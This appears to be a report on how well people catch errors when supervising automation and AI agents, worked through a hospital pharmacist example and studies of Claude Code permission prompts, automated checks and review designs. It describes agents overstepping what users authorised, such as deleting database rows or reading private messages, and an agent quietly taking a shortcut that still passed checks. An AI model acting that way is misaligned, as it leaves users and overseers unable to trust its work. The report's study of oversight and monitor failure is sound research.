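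Seeing the calculation did not help people catch the 90% aid's rare mistakes. Those who saw it rejected 65% of the aid's bad recommendations, even though the evidence against them was on the screen, while those who didn't see it rejected 67%. Among people who used the 65% aid and saw the calculation, the rejection rate was 76%.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less carefully at a system they knew to be reliable, but without tracking eye movements they can't rule out that some people looked and did not understand. For bad advice, the statistical evidence that the calculation affected the two aids differently is also weak. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence on attention. An explanation makes an order easier to check, but a pharmacist has little reason to check when the last 1,000 explanations were sound.

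### Taking over after passive monitoring

After the pharmacist notices a failure, she may still have to take over the work. Bainbridge described how hard it is to step in after a period of watching, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop* problem. It also affects drivers when their cars return control to them.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people perform a navigation task with help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had been using it took longer to make decisions. The slower decisions were associated with poor *situation awareness*, which is knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept, which suggests that designers can reduce it without removing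 the automation.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the same trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or takes on later stages as well. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

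| Outcome as automation increased | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make people worse at taking over after a breakdown. The effect on situation awareness was less consistent. It fell in five of 11 studies, did not change in four and rose in two. Tau shows only the direction of an effect, so readers cannot tell from the table whether the gain in routine work outweighs the loss after a breakdown. That depends on how often breakdowns happen and how much harm they do.

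The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if they need to be able to take over. This is sensible advice, but the −0.90 figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

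The hospital's agent is already past this point, because it chooses the drug and dose. The pharmacist can stop an order by refusing to sign it, but she does not have to choose one herself. The closest match to the experiments would be an outage during a busy night, when staff suddenly have to write and check every order themselves. How well they cope with an outage is a different question from how many wrong orders they notice while the agent appears to be working.

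Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that are hard to deduce from experiments. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis did use students and simplified tasks, and a hospital has procedures, colleagues and paper records that a laboratory lacks. The trade-off is a good reason for the hospital to rehearse an outage, but it cannot use the taus to estimate how many minutes its staff would lose or how many mistakes they would make.

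## What people catch when they supervise AI agents

The experiments described so far used gauges, X-ray images and autopilots. In 2026, researchers published several studies of people checking AI agents, mostly in programming. The results are broadly in line with the older ones, and some are worse.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated,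 but not on what. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Accounting for sampling error alone, the true rate would be between about 12% and 16%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but it may partly reflect who was still being tested. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, people who clicked through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who saw the command after answering 50 prompts.

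Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can only estimate their sensitivity (*d′*). Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, their *d′* was about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for the pharmacist in the earlier example. A 5% catch rate late in a session would then be hardly better than rejecting 3% of prompts at random, as someone who had stopped reading might do.

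The testers were probably less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and several said they pay less attention when an agent works in a controlled environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Nobody has measured either effect for these prompts, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a programmer would catch a dangerous command on her own project.

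Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that an automated check, which approves or blocks commands in the user's place, would become the default for most individual and team plans. This check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its experiment suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to do this.

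Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. It used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode. A programmer might choose manual approval because they are about to work on a live database, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the overall risk of either mode.

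### Why people approve commands and reject plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex and think harder about plans. This may be true, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous command and rejected nothing else would still approve 99.9% of commands.

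People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may prefer a different approach, or realise when they read the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. They see a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy, but get dozens of permission prompts during the work. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by putting the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others.

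A command can also be hard to judge even when the user reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems, and finds that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

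Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they handle permission requests from agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

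If Anthropic's testers had behaved the way these practitioners say they do, they should have caught far more than one in seven dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ, but it is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

Many Claude Code users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many actions that nobody reviewed.

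People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common and easy to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. They spent about eight seconds on each action, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped while allowing 94.1% of those the errands required, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

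Some of the misses are debatable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the catch rate rises to about two thirds. Yan showed people 18 actions, described each in plain language, and made more than a third of them excessive. Any of these differences could explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. No real money or data was at risk in Yan's experiment either, so low stakes alone cannot explain the 13.6%.

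Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for what the assistant could do. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action, but they felt about equally in control.

### Work that passes its tests

Reviewers often receive finished work instead of a request to act. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for jobs such as scheduling classes and billing members. The agent wrote two of the functions correctly. Two had defects that made the supplied tests fail, and the other two had silent defects that the tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

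Participants readily identified the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they could not move on until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Rarity can't explain these misses, since a third of the tasks contained a silent defect.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. So if the hospital asked its pharmacist how sure she was about each order she approved, her answers might not help much in finding the wrong ones. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

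The researchers also traced how far people got in checking each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages. People reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to reveal the problem. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would still give the right total, while a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the mistake. In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Telling these people to pay more attention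 would not necessarily have helped, because they also needed to know what to test and how to read the result.

Nine of 12 participants caught the billing defect, but only one of 12 people caught a scheduling defect that merged back-to-back classes. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Programming skill also seemed to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

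Success rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they were better at recognising and fixing defects. By then they also had reason to suspect that the tasks contained traps, unlike a reviewer who rarely learns what she has missed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% range for the second fix rate would run from almost zero to about 41%, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

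If the effect is real, scrutiny can fade faster than Lee and See's account would suggest, since they describe trust returning gradually after a fault. Both findings can be true, because a person can remain wary of an agent and still go back to quick checks after its next success. Either way, a hospital should not rely on one alarming mistake to keep its pharmacists careful for the rest of the week.

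The tasks were short and had planted defects, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The researchers also used a scripted agent rather than a current one. A professional reviewing a change to her own company's billing system would have more at stake and know the system better, but would also have much more code to read.

### Supervision in ordinary use

Field studies show how people arrange their supervision, but they rarely give a catch rate because nobody knows how many errors the agents made. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, people did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with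 about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is reasonable, but part of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance.

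In a sample that Claude classified, only about a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of turns to correct the agent or give it information. The data do not show how many errors they let pass.

Human involvement was also lower in more complex work. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are Claude's estimates, and Claude tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares may be lower. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

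Many organisations have given their agents less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 case studies and a survey of people working on 86 agents that were in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the results. Many teams had no quick automatic test to use instead. For example, when an agent handles insurance approvals, a mistake may be discovered only through a later financial loss or a delay for a patient.

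Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events, and agents have become much more capable since 2025, so these shares may not describe current practice. When an agent stops every few steps, a reviewer has less to inspect each time but more approvals to handle in a day. Anthropic's testers did worse as approvals accumulated, so more frequent stops could lower the catch rate at each stop.

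### How agents differ from laboratory automation

The newer results fit the older experiments in several ways. The 39% catch rate for silent defects is close to the 34% rate at which Sibley's participants caught targets their automation had missed. Both are far below the 92% in Gouraud's experiment, where an orange circle marked the danger. Anthropic's testers were doing other work when the dangerous command appeared, and in the 1993 flight simulation, doing other work made people miss automation failures.

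The 13.6% figure is much lower than the 70% of targets that Wolfe's volunteers found when 1% of bags contained one. One likely reason is that Wolfe's volunteers knew they were looking for targets, while nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. A pharmacist whose whole job is to find bad orders should do better than the testers, though the rarity of bad orders and the length of her sessions would still make them harder to catch.

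None of these studies varied the agent's error rate, so they do not test whether people check an agent less closely as it improves. The evidence for that still comes from older kinds of automation. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. They base this report partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which illustrates the problem without measuring it.

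An agent's work can be far longer than anything in the laboratory experiments. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. When Wang and colleagues studied failed agent runs, they left out seven logs they considered too long for any person or model to read in one pass. It can also be hard to see where a failure began. In 37 of 88 runs, the fault Wang and colleagues identified came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, partly because the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

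Laboratory experiments also usually run at a pace a person can follow, but an agent can change its plan while someone is still reading the previous one. Several agents may be working at once, and one of Salerno's interviewees said it was impossible to tell what they were all doing. Speed matters less when mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its February sample were irreversible, though that would still be 80 in every 10,000.

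The hardest errors to catch may be those in work that looks finished. In the biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

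A researcher there also described errors that leave a plot looking normal. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, each label can end up on the wrong video frame. He checked an analysis of walking flies by looking at whether the left and right legs alternated. This takes seconds and can expose a badly wrong analysis, but a shift of one frame would still look right.

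The pharmacist could face the same difficulty with a dose based on an outdated weight. The drug would be correct, the number plausible and the arithmetic sound. She could find the error only by looking up the patient's current weight, however carefully she read the order.

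## Calculating how many errors get past both agent and reviewer

An order based on an outdated weight harms the patient only if the agent places it and the pharmacist then misses it. The number of errors that escape each day therefore depends on both of them:

$$E = N \times p \times (1-h)$$

Here *N* is the number of actions a day, *p* is the residual error rate and *h* is the catch rate. Suppose one agent makes a harmful error in 1% of the hospital's 10,000 daily orders, and the pharmacist catches 60% of those 100 errors, so 40 escape. A better agent makes harmful errors in only 0.1% of orders, or ten a day, but the pharmacist now catches only 13.6% of them, so about 8.6 escape. The tenfold drop in the agent's error rate therefore reduces escaped errors by less than a factor of five.

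These catch rates come from other work and are only illustrative. The 60% is close to what Yan's participants achieved when more than a third of the actions were excessive, and the 13.6% comes from Anthropic's paid testers. Nobody has shown that one pharmacist's catch rate would fall from 60% to 13.6% as her agent improved. The formula also requires *h* and *p* to describe the same errors, and a catch rate measured on obvious overdoses is weak evidence of how often she would catch errors caused by outdated weights.

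### When a better agent makes the outcome worse

If a new agent makes *k* times fewer errors and the catch rate falls from *h*₁ to *h*₂, more errors escape than before only when

$$\frac{1-h_2}{k} > 1-h_1$$

The left side is largest, at 1/*k*, when the reviewer catches nothing. Escapes can therefore rise only if she used to catch more than 1 − 1/*k* of the errors, which is 90% for a tenfold improvement. If a pharmacist who caught 60% stopped checking, escapes would still fall from 40 a day to 10. If she had caught 95%, five errors a day would have escaped before the improvement, and escapes would rise if her catch rate then dropped below 50%.

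Most of the catch rates in the experiments above are well under 90%, so a tenfold improvement would usually outweigh any loss of attention. Small improvements are riskier. When a new version makes 20% fewer errors, a loss of attention can outweigh the improvement if the original catch rate was above 20%. For example, a pharmacist whose catch rate fell from 60% to 45% would let through 44 errors a day instead of 40.

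How far should a sensible reviewer's catch rate fall? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who weighs her checking time against the cost of a miss. If an order contains an error, she takes κ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it in the next minute does not change as she searches. Missing it costs *c* minutes of later work, while repairing it now costs *R*. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as the remaining error rate is above

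$$p^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The agent's own error rate does not appear in this formula, so a reviewer who knows that rate will check until the remaining error rate reaches *p*†, whichever agent she has. If κ is half a minute and missing an error is 5,000 minutes worse than repairing it, *p*† is one in 10,000, or one escaped error a day at the hospital. She would catch 99% of the errors from the 1% agent and 90% of those from the 0.1% agent. The better agent would halve her checking time, from 2.3 minutes an order to 1.15, but would not prevent any more harm. Fewer errors would escape only once the agent's own rate was below one in 10,000, when she would stop checking.

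If the reviewer overestimated the 0.1% agent and believed it erred only once in 10,000 orders, she would not check it at all, and ten errors a day would escape instead of one. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, which models workers who divide limited effort among projects. In their model, a more capable AI improves the joint result if workers judge the AI accurately, but greater capability can worsen the result over some range if workers overestimate the AI and withdraw effort too fast.

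The evidence for these models is thin. Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs and had the relevant costs written into its prompt. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, but the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in nine of 40 briefs. When it was given the true rate, it let none through. Unlike the reviewer in the model, it tended to check either everything or nothing. The experiment also does not show what a human reviewer would do.

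A pharmacist may also have little reason to weigh the full harm of a missed error, since most of it falls on the patient and the hospital. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. In a simple version, a hospital pays the pharmacist a bonus for each error she catches. If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times larger to keep her average reward per order the same.

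### More orders, higher stakes, less review

Harm can rise even if the reviewer is as careful as before, because organisations give a reliable agent more to do. This is probably the more common cause. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

The effects of changes in volume, review and stakes multiply. Suppose the hospital replaces its 1% agent with the 0.1% agent, triples the number of orders it handles, and asks the pharmacist to read one order in ten. She still catches 60% of the errors in the orders she reads, so her overall catch rate is 6%. About 28 errors a day then escape (30,000 × 0.001 × 0.94), still fewer than the 40 before. But if the new work includes chemotherapy and the average escaped error does twice as much harm, the total harm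 is about 40% greater than before.

Users of Claude Code have been reducing their own review in this way. Anthropic reports that the share of command-line users with a rule that lets some commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026. It also reports that business users of its automated check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Those users may have differed from others to begin with, but if an agent takes 25% more actions, the escape rate per action has to fall by 20% to keep the total number of escaped errors the same.

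### Working backwards from a target

A hospital can also start from the number of escapes it is prepared to accept, *E*\*, and calculate the catch rate it needs:

$$h \geq 1 - \frac{E^*}{N p}$$

With ten harmful errors a day, a target of one escape a week means all the checks together can miss only one error in 70, a catch rate of about 98.6%. The target is an average, so even a hospital that met it would have two or more escapes in about a quarter of weeks. The calculation should use the upper bound on *p* from testing rather than the best estimate.

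According to guidance on industrial control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a failure rate as low as one in 100. The hospital's target is close to that limit, and its pharmacist has a harder job than an operator responding to an alarm, because many of the errors are silent.

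At 30 seconds each, reading 10,000 orders a day would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten pharmacists could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. One pharmacist could read 960 in a shift. Even if she caught every error in those, her catch rate over all the orders would be only 9.6%, unless something directed her to the risky ones.

The alternative is to improve the agent. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, the agent could make at most one harmful error in 28,000 orders and still meet the target. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 84,000 test orders without a harmful error.

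### Why most alarms are false

An automated check can read every order and pass the doubtful ones to the pharmacist. Suppose it flags 89% of harmful orders and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. On an average day it flags 8.9 harmful orders and about 500 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. With *f* as the share of good orders it flags, the general formula is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

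When *p* is small, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 89% to 100% would barely change that share. For half the alarms to be right, the check could flag only about one good order in 1,100.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for an early version of its check on agent actions. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower stage then re-examines whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Applying those rates to the hospital's orders gives:

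| Check | Harmful orders flagged a day | Good orders flagged a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (89% caught, 5% false alarms) | 8.9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Anthropic's first stage (93.4%, 8.5%) | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages (83%, 0.4%) | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets one more error through each day. The sample had only 52 bad actions, so the full check's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. If the hospital's agent became ten times more reliable and the check stayed the same, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 17% to about 2%.

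A check can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Reading the 500 flagged orders takes about four hours, compared with 83 hours for all orders, and harmful orders are about 18 times as common among the flagged orders as among all orders. But if the pharmacist reads only flagged orders, the hospital stops an error only when the check flags it and she agrees. If the check flags 89% of harmful orders and she correctly upholds 80% of those alarms, together they catch 71% of harmful orders. The check would catch 89% if it blocked every flagged order by itself.

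### Checks that miss the same errors

Two checks provide more protection when either one can stop an order. If the automated check misses 11% of errors and the pharmacist, reading every order herself, misses 40%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 4.4% escape. That is correct only if they miss errors independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula for two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

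$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The result can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. For the hospital, it could therefore be as high as 11%, which is about eight escapes a week instead of three.

The two checks' misses can be correlated even when neither check influences the other, because some errors are hard for both to catch. Suppose half of the harmful orders contain a plainly excessive dose, which each check misses 10% of the time, and half rely on an outdated weight, which each misses 90% of the time. Both checks miss 1% of the first kind and 81% of the second, so 41% of all the harmful orders get past both. Multiplying each check's overall miss rate of 50% would give only 25%.

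Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem for readers who search breast X-rays for cancer with a computer's help. In their example, which uses invented numbers chosen to be realistic in size, the reader and computer together missed 18.9% of cancers. Making the computer ten times better on the easy cases, which were 90% of the total, reduced this only to 18.7%, because readers did nearly as well on those cases without its help. The same improvement on the difficult 10% reduced it to 17.1%. A hospital choosing an automated check should therefore look for one that catches the errors its pharmacists miss, even if another check performs better on average.

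A second AI model may not be a very independent check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the reviewing model comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, and has only the code to judge by, the two together miss nearly as much as one alone. Using a model from another family seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Judging short statements is much simpler than reviewing an agent's work, so these percentages may not apply there. Giving the check different information, such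 as the patient's current weight from the ward's own records, would address the shared error more directly.

An earlier check can also make the next reviewer less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The students who worked after the robot therefore missed about twice as many, although they looked over nearly the whole of each board. A hospital that measured its pharmacists' catch rate before installing an automated check would probably overestimate how many errors they catch afterwards.

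Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for this kind of dependence between people. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its equations in a single form. If a person normally fails with probability *m*, then after an earlier person or action has failed, the probability becomes

$$m' = a + (1-a)\,m$$

where *a* is the degree of dependence. For two pharmacists who each miss 10% of the hospital's 70 harmful orders a week, the standard levels give:

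| Dependence | *a* | Both miss | Escapes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| Low | 5% | 1.45% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| High | 50% | 5.5% | 3.9 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 7.0 |

Two very good pharmacists would narrowly miss the target of one escape a week if dependence were low, and miss it badly if dependence were high. The standard dependence levels are rough guesses. Yang and Park point out that engineers have used them for over 40 years without a documented basis. Their own estimates for eight pairs of actions by student reactor operators ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rested on only one or two joint failures.

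Safety regulators are wary of claims of independence for this reason. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assess layers of protection at fuel and chemical sites. HSE gives no credit for an operator as a separate layer if that operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. By the same standard, a pharmacist would not count as a separate layer if they saw the same patient record as the agent or also had to answer the phone.

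### What a person added to an automated check

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands allows a direct calculation of how much a person adds. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the testers rejected 143. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
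|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to review about 175,000 commands for each extra dangerous one they stopped.

The testers' low catch rate explains much of this, but their misses also overlapped with those of the check. They rejected 14.6% of the commands it blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The correlation was only about 0.09, but it more than halved the number of these commands that testers caught. A difference this large between the two rejection rates would arise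 by chance less than 1% of the time if all 1,053 trials were independent, though they may not have been if the same few commands came up repeatedly.

Catching few errors does not by itself make a reviewer redundant. If the testers' 143 rejections had included all 116 commands that the check allowed, nothing would have escaped. The combined catch rate depends on what the person catches among the errors that the check misses:

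$$h_{\text{both}} = h_{\text{check}} + (1-h_{\text{check}}) \times h_{\text{person, given the check missed}}$$

A careful expert could do far better than 5.2% on those errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined when it built the check, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. The user knows what she meant, which gives her information that helps her catch these errors. The testers lacked this knowledge because they were not working on their own projects.

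*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) offers some support from a different task. It compares three AI reviewers with people who had commented on instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised 5% to 7% of the human concerns that could be checked against facts, and at most 2.2% of those that required judging whether an instruction should exist. The people who wrote the files had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, so most of these concerns were substantive. Because the comparison uses the human comments as its standard, it doesn't measure how many real problems the people overlooked.

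An expert who caught 80% of the errors the automated check missed would raise the combined rate from 89% to 97.8%. To reach the hospital's 98.6%, the pharmacist would have to catch 87% of those errors and never wrongly dismiss a correct alarm. With the 5% false-alarm rate, about one in every 8,600 unflagged orders would be harmful, and reading all the unflagged orders would take her 79 hours a day.

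## Choosing what a person checks and when

Reading orders for 79 hours a day is too much work for one pharmacist, so the hospital has to choose which orders a person checks and when. The table compares seven designs. It assumes 10,000 orders a day, ten of them harmful, and 30 seconds for each order a pharmacist reads.

| Design | Pharmacist time a day | Errors it misses | Signs that it is failing |
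|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | 83 hours | Silent errors, and almost any error once approval is routine | Approvals take a second or two; refusals nearly disappear |
| Approve plans and irreversible orders | 8 hours if one order in ten qualifies | A wrong detail inside a good plan; orders wrongly classed as reversible | The agent's work departs from approved plans |
| Watch live, with power to stop | 24 hours, with one person on duty | Errors that look normal or take effect too fast | Stops arrive after the drug has been given |
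| Automated check escalates | 24 minutes for 48 flags | Errors the check passes; correct alarms the pharmacist dismisses | Nearly all alarms are false; harm turns up among passed orders |
| Agent escalates when unsure | 4 hours if it escalates 5% | Confident errors | Escalated orders are wrong no more often than the rest |
| Inspect 200 orders afterwards | 1 hour 40 minutes | 98% of harmful orders, and harm already done | The same fault keeps returning |
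| No live review, only engineered limits | None per order | Anything wrong inside the limits | Staff keep widening or overriding the limits |

Most products combine several of these approaches. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 21 agent systems. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules in advance. The researchers judged that no approach gives strong protection for little effort.

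### Approving actions and plans

A pharmacist who approves every order has a chance to catch every error, but she may still miss most of them, since the catch rate for Claude Code's permission prompts was only 13.6%. If she approves a plan instead, she has to pay attention only once, before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the proposal.

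Plan review can also become a formality. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line, a reasonable way to divide the effort.

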